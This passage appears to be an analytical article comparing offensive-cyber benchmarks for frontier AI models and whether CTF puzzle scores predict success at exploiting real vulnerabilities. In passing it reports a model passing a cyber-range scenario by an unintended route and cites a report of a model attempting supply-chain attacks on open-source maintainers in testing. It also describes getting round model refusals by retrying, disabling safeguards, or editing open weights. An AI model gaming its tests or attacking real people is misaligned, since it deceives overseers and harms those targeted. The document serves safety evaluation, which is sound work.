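PortBench ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench, and its scores correlate with ExploitBench scores at 0.90. SWE-bench Verified scores correlate with ExploitBench scores at 0.88. Each correlation is weak evidence alone, but both are consistent with the 2025 result for SWE-bench Verified.

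CAISI had also run the CTF suite for its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In that evaluation, Opus 4.6 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.4 mini scored 32 percent. V4 Pro also got 32 percent, but CAISI estimated that figure from a subset of the challenges using item response theory, which infers a model's ability from the tasks it solved and failed. CAISI's July table has no ExploitBench score for V4 Pro, so its results can't be used to compare the two tests. They do show how much the choice of tests can matter. V4 Pro looked roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's benchmarks, which included this CTF suite.

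### Short tasks and simulated networks in the UK

The UK institute, AISI, has its own suite of short hacking tasks, in which models find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. The tasks test largely the same skills as a CTF suite, including reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time, 18 need a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in the field (apprentice), 19 need three to ten years (practitioner), and 8 need more than ten (expert).

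On expert-level CTF tasks, AISI found the same near-tie as CAISI. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6, gentic.news reported.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must chain many attacks together. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a third of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

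The short tasks are becoming too easy for such models. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that AISI expects to take a person more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI lifted the limit. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate how long a task the models can complete.

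The short tasks are still useful for testing weaker models. AISI has used both kinds of test to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds an earlier closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. The results below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

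| Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results on short tasks | Gap | Result on The Last Ones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. Both models lagged less on short tasks than on the network, so a tester who looked only at short tasks would have underestimated the lag on the network.

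AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, perhaps because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a plan for that long. The gap is also a coarse measure, because it can only take values that match release dates. GLM-5.2's two results differ by only one release in Anthropic's series, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5, but that changes the gap by about three months.

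A cyber range is also not a real-vulnerability benchmark, because experts build the network and plant a route through it, much as a CTF author does. AISI's comparison therefore mostly shows how performance changes when tasks get longer.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation explanation

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's latest open-weight model, in July 2026. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. That is far above the 57 percent for Mythos Preview two weeks earlier, so the comparison group or the set-up must have changed. GLM-5.2's score had also risen by about 3 points, roughly twice the difference expected between two runs given CAISI's published errors.

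The gap was widest at the highest level, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the best American models achieved on an average of 20. Triggering every flaw is enough to score 31 percent, so a model can score 32 percent with very little control over the browser. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

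Because of how Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on it, and they report no CTF score. The nearest substitute comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-step attack scenarios. Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where the targets are real software and hardware. GLM-5.2 had solved nothing in either benchmark, so the FrontierCyber results alone would not have shown a difference between the two models.

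The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 might be strong in general but weak at exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training a model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable, a practice called distillation. Because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, outputs collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but hardly any exploit development, and a model trained on them would have the same imbalance.

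If this is right, distilled models should do better on general tests, and perhaps on CTF puzzles, than their exploit scores suggest. Kimi K3 does have strong general scores. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page reports 93.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, which equals GPT-5.5's score and beats Opus 4.8's 91.0. But GLM-5.2 scores 91.2, so the test hardly separates these models any more and can't show that Kimi K3's weakness is specific to hacking.

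CTF scores would be a better check, and GLM-5.2 is the only Chinese model in CAISI's July table with scores on both hacking tests. It trails Opus 4.8 by 9 points on the CTF suite and 17 on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview by 26 and 36, so it looks relatively weak at exploits compared with the Claude models. But it trails GPT-5.5 by more on the CTF suite (31 points) than on ExploitBench (19), so the Claude models could equally well be unusually strong at exploit development. Kratsios's accusation was about Moonshot, and whether Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, trained on Claude's outputs is a separate question.

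A simpler explanation is that exploit development is hard and comes late. GPT-5.5 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution in Lee and Brumley's standard runs either, and distillation isn't needed to explain that failure. Moonshot's next model also supports this explanation.

### Moonshot's filtered training

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights, but kept the ordinary programming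 tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own exploit test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The targets are recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual defences switched on. A version trained on the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 percent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the original Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent.

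All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19, 17, 7 and 18. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the security material was removed. Chance could easily explain that difference, since its standard error is about 11 percentage points if the two versions are treated as independent. The filter may have worked, but this test is too small to show it. The rise from 7 tasks to 19 is far too large for chance to explain.

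That rise weakens the distillation explanation, because Moonshot's own further training was apparently enough to improve the model's exploit development from mediocre to good within three months. It doesn't refute the explanation, because Moonshot hasn't disclosed its training data, and the new data could have included outputs from other models.

Neither Constantin nor Maier gives a CTF score for either version, so it is unknown whether the filter lowered CTF ability. If a filter lowered exploit scores but not CTF scores, or the reverse, that would show that the two can change independently in a single model, where differences between companies can't explain the result.

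Kimi K3's results also show that two tests of real flaws can produce very different scores. It achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench. The two tests differed in their targets, hints and number of attempts.

### Safeguards and the order of models

The American models' scores in CAISI's July table all come from versions that the public can't use. Developers normally add system-level safeguards to these models, such as separate programs that watch a conversation and cut it off. CAISI ran its capability tests with these safeguards disabled to measure what the models can do at their best, but it left in place the refusals that developers train into the models. Its scores for every model could therefore still be too low, including those for GLM-5.2, whose users can remove the refusals by altering the weights.

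Active safeguards could change the models' order quite easily. If they blocked a fifth of the CTF challenges that Opus 4.8 would otherwise solve, its score would fall to GLM-5.2's. On ExploitBench, they would have to remove 44 percent of Opus 4.8's score, or 63 percent of Mythos Preview's, to bring either model level with GLM-5.2.

Safeguards may affect the two kinds of test differently, because refusals depend heavily on how a request looks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, which included sabotage and evading defences, but none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building working exploits but state no bad purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got round this by trying again. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have recorded those refusals as a lack of skill.

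Stronger models often have stronger safeguards, which can hide or reverse a real difference in ability when models are compared by benchmark score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those requests are more blatant than most benchmark tasks, so the percentages can't be converted directly into lost benchmark points. But a leaderboard that used the public versions of both models could underrate Astra more than Sol.

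It is often hard to tell afterwards whether refusals have lowered a model's score. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) ranks models on 100 web targets that its makers built from their own security research. In November, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro had each solved 12 of them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 21. Refusals, which BB Arena tracks, might explain Sol's low place. The format might also explain it, since the models get no source code or hints, and a target counts only if the model completes all four stages of the attack.

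### Newer models in autumn 2026

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both short tasks and real targets. The short tasks, called the Atomic suite, are self-contained exercises in network attacks, exploiting vulnerabilities and evading detection. The table gives Irregular's figures from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (multi-step scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
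| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra also solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once, and Irregular found it stronger than Sol on all three suites. This is weak evidence that short tasks predict success on real systems, because even two unrelated tests would rank two models in the same order half the time. The score of 20 out of 22 would also have been a badly misleading forecast of how often Astra would succeed on real systems. Scoring explains part of the gap, since a short task counted as solved after one success in several attempts, but not all of it, since Astra solved no Elite challenges. The difficulty labels aren't a reliable guide either, as Sol did no worse on Hard targets than on Easy ones.

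AISI's newest published test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), introduces Zero Energy, a simulated company network built without a deliberate way in, so the model has to find one. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an infrastructure fault ending its twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol and Astra rank in the same order as in Irregular's tests, but here the gap between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra is the largest possible.

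Like Cybench, the public version of ExploitBench is now saturated. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it. OpenAI also rebuilt the benchmark with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder. Astra may also have seen discussions of the older ones, or even working exploits for them, during its training. In that case, its score on the public version partly reflected what it remembered, a familiar problem with old CTF puzzles that evidently affects real-vulnerability benchmarks too.

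## OpenAI's models on professional CTF challenges and CVE-Bench

The government tests compare several companies' models at a single point in time, while OpenAI's system cards track one company's models from release to release. Since late 2025, the cards have covered both CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, and most have also covered OpenAI's own cyber range.

### Scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

The CTF column covers public challenges that OpenAI's in-house expert rated as needing professional skill. The Codex models are OpenAI's versions for programming, and Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. A dash marks a score that OpenAI published only in a chart or not at all.

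| Model | Card | Professional CTF (%) | CVE-Bench (%) | Cyber range (% of 15 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 27 | – | None of an earlier set of 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 76 | Below 87 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Dec 2025 | – | 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 47 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Dec 2025 | Above 76 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90 | 80 |
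| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Mar 2026 | Below 96.3 | Below 90 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 96.7 (new, harder set) | Slightly above GPT-5.5 | – |

The first two CTF scores come from Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, which gives success rates of 27 percent for August 2025 and 76 percent for November, the months of the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system cards. It doesn't name the difficulty level. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI shows both scores only in charts, and the figures of 96.3 percent for CTFs and 93.1 percent for CVE-Bench come from Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The CVE-Bench figure fits OpenAI's set-up of three runs on each of 34 tasks, since 95 successes in 102 runs would be 93.1 percent. The CTF figure can't be checked this way because OpenAI doesn't state how many challenges that set contained.

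There are too few exact pairs of scores to estimate a correlation reliably. But the cards describe in words the direction of most score changes, which is enough to compare releases.

The range scores are hard to compare across system cards because OpenAI kept adding scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 82 percent of 11 scenarios in OpenAI's December card and 60 percent of 15 in the February card. Its score fell only because it failed all four new scenarios. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 47 percent is a lower bound, since OpenAI assumed it would fail those four without fully testing it.

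The CTF set changed as well. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates the original set-up, which OpenAI used up to o3, from a revised one for GPT-5 and later. OpenAI had added more recent challenges and removed trivial ones in July 2025. The o3 score in o3's own card and the GPT-5 score in GPT-5's card therefore come from different tests. According to the security company XBOW (2025), the GPT-5 card itself showed GPT-5 slightly below o3 on CTF challenges, and GPT-5 solved none of the range scenarios unaided.

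### What 12 attempts do to a score

GPT-5.5's two scores measure different things, though they look almost equal. OpenAI runs the model 16 times on each CTF challenge and reports pass@12, while for CVE-Bench it reports pass@1, averaged over three runs.

A model with a 20 percent chance of solving each CTF challenge on any one attempt fails 12 times in a row with probability 0.8¹² = 0.069, so its pass@12 score is 93.1 percent. GPT-5.5 got the same score on CVE-Bench, where the score is the percentage of runs that succeed.

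The usual way to estimate pass@12 from 16 runs is to calculate the chance that 12 of them, picked at random, include at least one success.

| Successful runs out of 16 | Score for that challenge at pass@1 | Score at pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 75% |
| 2 | 13% | 95% |
| 3 | 19% | 99% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI describes its metric as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" but doesn't give a formula. If it chose the best 12 runs rather than 12 random ones, one success in 16 runs would earn full credit.

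The 20 percent example exaggerates how much extra attempts usually help, because it assumes every challenge is equally hard. A model solves some challenges nearly every time and others never, and extra attempts change nothing on either kind. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on expert-level CTF tasks before its launch, and OpenAI reports that the model scored 66.7 percent at pass@1 and 90.5 percent at pass@5. If every task had been equally hard, its pass@5 score would have been 99.6 percent.

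*NYU CTF Bench*, a suite from New York University's hacking competitions, is even closer to OpenAI's test, since Epoch AI describes OpenAI's challenges as a filtered subset of it. *CyberEvolver* reports results from running an unmodified agent 16 times per task. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5's score rose from 30.4 percent at pass@1 to 39.6 percent at pass@16 on the NYU suite, but only from 18.3 to 20.0 percent on CVE-Bench in the zero-day setting. Because the gain differs between benchmarks, subtracting a fixed number of points from a pass@12 score would not make it comparable with pass@1.

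Extra attempts can also change how models rank. In the same zero-day runs, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B ranked second of four models at pass@1, with 14.7 percent, but tied for last at pass@16, with 15.0 percent. It solved nearly the same tasks every time, so extra attempts added almost nothing to its score.

The mismatch exists because OpenAI uses the CTF set to find out what a model can do at its best, and CVE-Bench to find out how consistently it can carry out fairly simple attacks. Consistency matters because an attacker who fails often is easier to detect. CVE-Bench also covers only web applications, while the CTF set includes cryptography, reverse engineering and attacks on compiled programs as well. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI gives the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw, so the model has to probe the site from outside. CAISI did provide source code, so its CVE-Bench scores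 aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

### Two scores that both rise with time

Read from top to bottom, the table suggests that CTF and CVE-Bench scores go together. But both would rise over a year of releases even if neither contained any information about the other. Take six invented releases:

| Release | CTF (%) | Change | Real vulnerabilities (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | | 10 | |
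| 2 | 40 | +10 | 30 | +20 |
| 3 | 60 | +20 | 40 | +10 |
| 4 | 70 | +10 | 60 | +20 |
| 5 | 90 | +20 | 70 | +10 |
| 6 | 100 | +10 | 90 | +20 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns of scores is 3,900 / √(3,750 × 4,200) = 0.98, but the correlation between the changes in those scores from one release to the next is −1. When OpenAI's gain on CTF challenges was larger than average, its gain on real vulnerabilities was smaller than average. The scores still correlate because late releases are above average on both tests and early ones are below average on both. Any other quantity that grew steadily over the same period would also correlate with them.

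Release dates alone predict some of OpenAI's CVE-Bench scores. The scores were 87 in December 2025, 90 in February and 93.1 in April, a rise of about 3 points every two months. Extending the line from the first two scores would have predicted 93 for GPT-5.5 without using a CTF score. But the prediction for GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored below 90, would have been too high. CTF scores are useful only if they improve predictions in cases like GPT-5.4.

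OpenAI credits part of GPT-5.2-Codex's gains on both the professional CTF challenges and CVE-Bench to compaction, in which a model condenses its earlier work when its context window fills up and then continues. Compaction helps with any long task, so it can raise both scores without the model learning anything about hacking. OpenAI also cites compaction when reporting that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench.

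### Changes between releases

Comparing changes in scores removes most of a steady trend. The next table shows how scores changed across OpenAI's strongest models. Each cyber range comparison uses the same scenarios for both models.

| From | To | CTF | CVE-Bench | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | Up | Up slightly | 82 → 73 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | No change | 87 → 90 | 53 → 80 |
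| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | Down | 80 → 73 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Up | Up | 73 → 93 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up (new set) | Up slightly | – |

CTF and CVE-Bench scores rose together in three of the four steps where both directions are known, and they never moved in opposite directions. This is only weak evidence that one predicts the other, because if two unrelated tests each improved at 80 percent of releases, both would improve at 64 percent of them by chance.

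GPT-5.3-Codex is the only release that gained on CVE-Bench but not on the CTF set. OpenAI interprets the 3-point gain as a sign of greater consistency, which pass@12 would barely reflect. But the gain amounts to only about three more successful runs out of 102. The standard error of such a difference from run-to-run variation can be as high as 4.4 points, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have improved on CVE-Bench.

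GPT-5.3-Codex's gain on the cyber range is much harder to dismiss. It passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. It failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed by an unintended route, which OpenAI then closed. In one of the five, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use it to take over the server. In a CTF challenge, the model would have been told at the outset to analyse that program.

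The difference affected OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating, which is for models that could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Two months later it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first of its models to pass the thresholds on all three tests. The two models had equal CTF scores, so a tester who used only the CTF set would have seen no difference between them.

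The range isn't a perfect reference either. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed one fewer scenario there than GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI reports that it solved 5 of the 11 challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attacks, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved none. Success rates on Irregular's short tasks changed little. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86, 72 and 53 percent in the three categories, and GPT-5.4 scored 88, 73 and 48 percent. Irregular had run GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own programming tool, so a different harness may explain some of the improvement on the long attacks.

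### Smaller and weaker models

Comparing models from the same period is another way to avoid the time trend. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster and weaker variant of GPT-5.5, scored between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 on both the CTF set and CVE-Bench. It also scored between them on a 13-scenario version of the range, with 77 percent compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 92 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 Instant with far more reasoning than users get, so its scores reflect its maximum performance.

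The results are less consistent for the GPT-5.6 family. On the new CTF set, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) ranks Sol first, followed by the mid-sized Terra, GPT-5.5, the small Luna and GPT-5.4. For CVE-Bench, it reports only that the GPT-5.6 models do slightly better than previous generations. Taken literally, this would put Luna above GPT-5.5, the reverse of their CTF order. Any lead would be small, because GPT-5.5 was already only 7 points below the maximum score.

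ExploitGym separates these models better. It has 869 flaws in real software. For each one, the model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into code execution. OpenAI found the same grouping as on the CTF set, with Sol ahead, Terra near GPT-5.5 and Luna near GPT-5.4. So within one family of models, the CTF order matched the order on a demanding real-vulnerability benchmark.

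OpenAI relied on this order in its safety argument. It tested Sol against widely used, well-defended software and found that the model couldn't produce a working critical exploit. It then extended the conclusion to Terra and Luna because they had done worse than Sol on tests such as the CTF set. Like xAI's argument about Grok 4.20, this assumes that models rank in the same order on puzzles and on real targets. The assumption is safer here because the models come from one developer and the ExploitGym results are consistent with it.

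### What OpenAI did when the scores ran out

In April 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 had saturated its CTF set, and it did not run the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro on it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a new set of 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored 96.7 percent on the new set, saturating it in the first system card to use it.

Choosing challenges this way makes GPT-5.3-Codex look worse than an impartial selection of hard challenges would, because some of its failures will have been bad luck and others reflect its particular weak spots. A comparison between GPT-5.3-Codex and Sol on those 63 challenges would therefore overstate the progress between them.

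GPT-5.5 failed only about 7 of 102 runs on CVE-Bench, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI hasn't declared the benchmark saturated, and it used version 1.0 again for GPT-5.6 as one of two tests for its High threshold.

For the next level, Critical, OpenAI relies on VulnLMP, which it introduced with GPT-5.5. The model spends days looking for unknown flaws in widely used software, including browsers, and a separate checker has to confirm any attack. GPT-5.5 found credible memory errors and in some cases gained some control over the program, but it never completed an exploit. OpenAI attributes this to the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into control. Its scores above 90 percent on both the CTF set and CVE-Bench did not reveal this limit.

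With GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped using its own cyber range and added ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in browser engines. Harder targets had become necessary because GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 of Irregular's short tasks, according to the GPT-5.6 system card. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 challenges and Sol solved 19 of 197, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten.

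## Cybench and CyberGym: Claude models and the public leaderboard

Anthropic ran out of hard CTF challenges in the same spring as OpenAI. It reports pass@1 on both Cybench and CyberGym, so its two sets of scores are easier to compare with each other than OpenAI's.

### The same models on both tests

The scores below are percentages from two Anthropic safety reports. The first is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February. The second is the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, including its charts of Cybench and CyberGym scores.

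| Model | Cybench, February card (37 tasks) | Cybench, April card (35 tasks) | CyberGym, Level 1 (1,507 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | – | 29.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 79 | 89 | 51.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 96 | 65 |
| Opus 4.6 | 93 | 100 | 66.6 |
| Mythos Preview | – | 100 | 83 |

No pair of models changes order between the two tests. For the four models in the April card, the Pearson correlation is 0.87. With only four models, all from one company, a shared upward trend could produce most of this correlation, as with OpenAI's releases.

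The CyberGym score rose by 16 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and by another 16 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The Cybench score rose by 11 points between the first two models but didn't change with Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 already had full marks.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Both Opus models have two Cybench scores because Anthropic found that its grader had rejected some correct flags. The April card also leaves out two more tasks than the February card, but this can't explain the whole change. Even if both models had failed those two tasks on every attempt, leaving them out would have raised Opus 4.6 only from 93 to 98 percent and Opus 4.5 from 79 to 84 percent, below their new scores of 100 and 89 percent.

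So the faulty grader lowered Opus 4.5's score by about 5 points or more, which exceeds the 4-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic called Cybench saturated when Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent. Grader errors account for at least 2 of the missing 7 points, and the two tasks left out in April could account for the other 5.

### Why a full score can't rank models

Mythos Preview made 10 attempts at each of 35 tasks and succeeded in all 350. A model that failed one attempt in a hundred would have only a 3 percent chance of doing this (0.99³⁵⁰ = 0.03), so Mythos Preview's true success rate on these tasks is almost certainly above 99 percent. More attempts would make that figure more precise, but they wouldn't separate Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6, because these tasks don't require the skills that make one of them the better hacker.

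Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same Cybench score, but they scored 67 and 83 on CyberGym. Any rule that forecasts CyberGym scores from Cybench scores alone must therefore produce the same forecast for both models, and the best such forecast, 75, is off by 8 points for each.

Saturation also undermines the kind of safety argument xAI made for Grok 4.20, which relied on the model not outperforming the best existing ones. Once the best models score 100 percent on Cybench, no new model can score higher, however dangerous it is.

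Harder CTF challenges can still test models that have reached the limit of Cybench. Anthropic's February card also gives results by category for 49 CTF challenges, which combine Cybench tasks with others that the company and outside experts designed to be harder than public ones. Opus 4.6 solved 45 of the 49 with up to 30 attempts at each. It solved every Cybench task at least once, so the four it missed, two in cryptography and two in attacks on compiled programs, must be among the others. In July, the best model still left about 30 percent of CAISI's harder CTF suite unsolved.

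### What Anthropic uses instead

Anthropic gives two reasons for moving away from Cybench. The first is that models have saturated the suite, which the April card describes as "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". The second, which would apply even to a harder version of Cybench, is that Anthropic now cares more about finding and exploiting flaws in real software than about what it calls gamified benchmarks, and it considers CyberGym a better reflection of what a model can do.

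The next relevant card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, came out in late May. It has no Cybench section but reports results on CyberGym, ExploitBench and two of Anthropic's own tests, on the Firefox browser and on OSS-Fuzz projects.

In the Firefox test, the model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and must turn one into an attack that copies a secret file, with the browser's outer defences removed. Mythos Preview far outperformed Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all the successful runs exploited the same two bugs, whichever group they started from, so the 250 trials are much less informative than 250 separate tests would be. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Sonnet 4.6 did better, apparently because it had been picking them as the most promising and then failing to exploit them. The choice of two bugs can therefore noticeably change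 a model's score on a benchmark of real flaws.

In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model must find a bug by itself and then turn it into an attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, got some credit on 38 percent of targets and never hijacked a program. Mythos Preview got some credit on 77 percent and hijacked 12.

Anthropic may be phasing out CyberGym too. Its summary of the later Mythos 5.1 lists ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among the tests, but not CyberGym.

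### Two CyberGym scores for Opus 4.6

Anthropic first reported a CyberGym score of 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI lists the model at 74 percent, a figure from a note in the system card for Opus 4.7, but doesn't mention why the score changed.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 7 points. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two runs of an unchanged model is at most 1.7 points, so the gap is over four standard errors. The model and the benchmark have the same names in both cases, so the most likely cause is a change in the set-up, such as the tools, the budget or the grading.

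Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by 16 points using Opus 4.6's old score and by 9 using its new one. The 9-point gap is a fair comparison only if Mythos Preview had the benefit of the same changes. The old score of 67 is safer to compare with Mythos Preview's 83, because both scores in the table above come from the April card and from runs with the same stated settings.

Opus 4.7 isn't directly comparable with the other models in the series because Anthropic experimented during its training with ways to reduce its hacking abilities without reducing its other abilities. Any low score could reflect that effort, and CTF scores might be worse predictors of real-vulnerability scores for a model trained this way.

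### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The blog post *How good is Mythos?* concluded in May 2026 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were essentially tied at hacking. Its strongest evidence that Mythos Preview was not a large advance came from CyberGym, which it treated as unsaturated. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. The standard error of that 1.3-point gap is about 1.4 points, so the two models were level on CyberGym.

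Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, counting runs with and without automatic reminders. No other model achieved it on any of them in the same harness. Anthropic, where Cheng and colleagues work, ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's makers checked the results and transcripts. Mythos Preview also finished well ahead of GPT-5.5 in CAISI's own runs.

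Mythos Preview also came first on ExploitGym, by far the larger test. The edition that Cheng and colleagues used covers 898 flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to fetch a flag. An AI judge decides whether the attack used the intended flaw. By default, some of the software's defences are off.

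Cheng and colleagues give exact counts for two Claude models, which makes it possible to follow the same pair from puzzles to full exploits:

| Test | What the model has to achieve | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Recover a flag from a puzzle | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym | Trigger a described flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym, any flaw | Run code and fetch the flag | 36 of 898 (4.0%) | 226 of 898 (25.2%) |
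| ExploitGym, intended flaw only | The same, through the given flaw | 15 of 898 (1.7%) | 157 of 898 (17.5%) |

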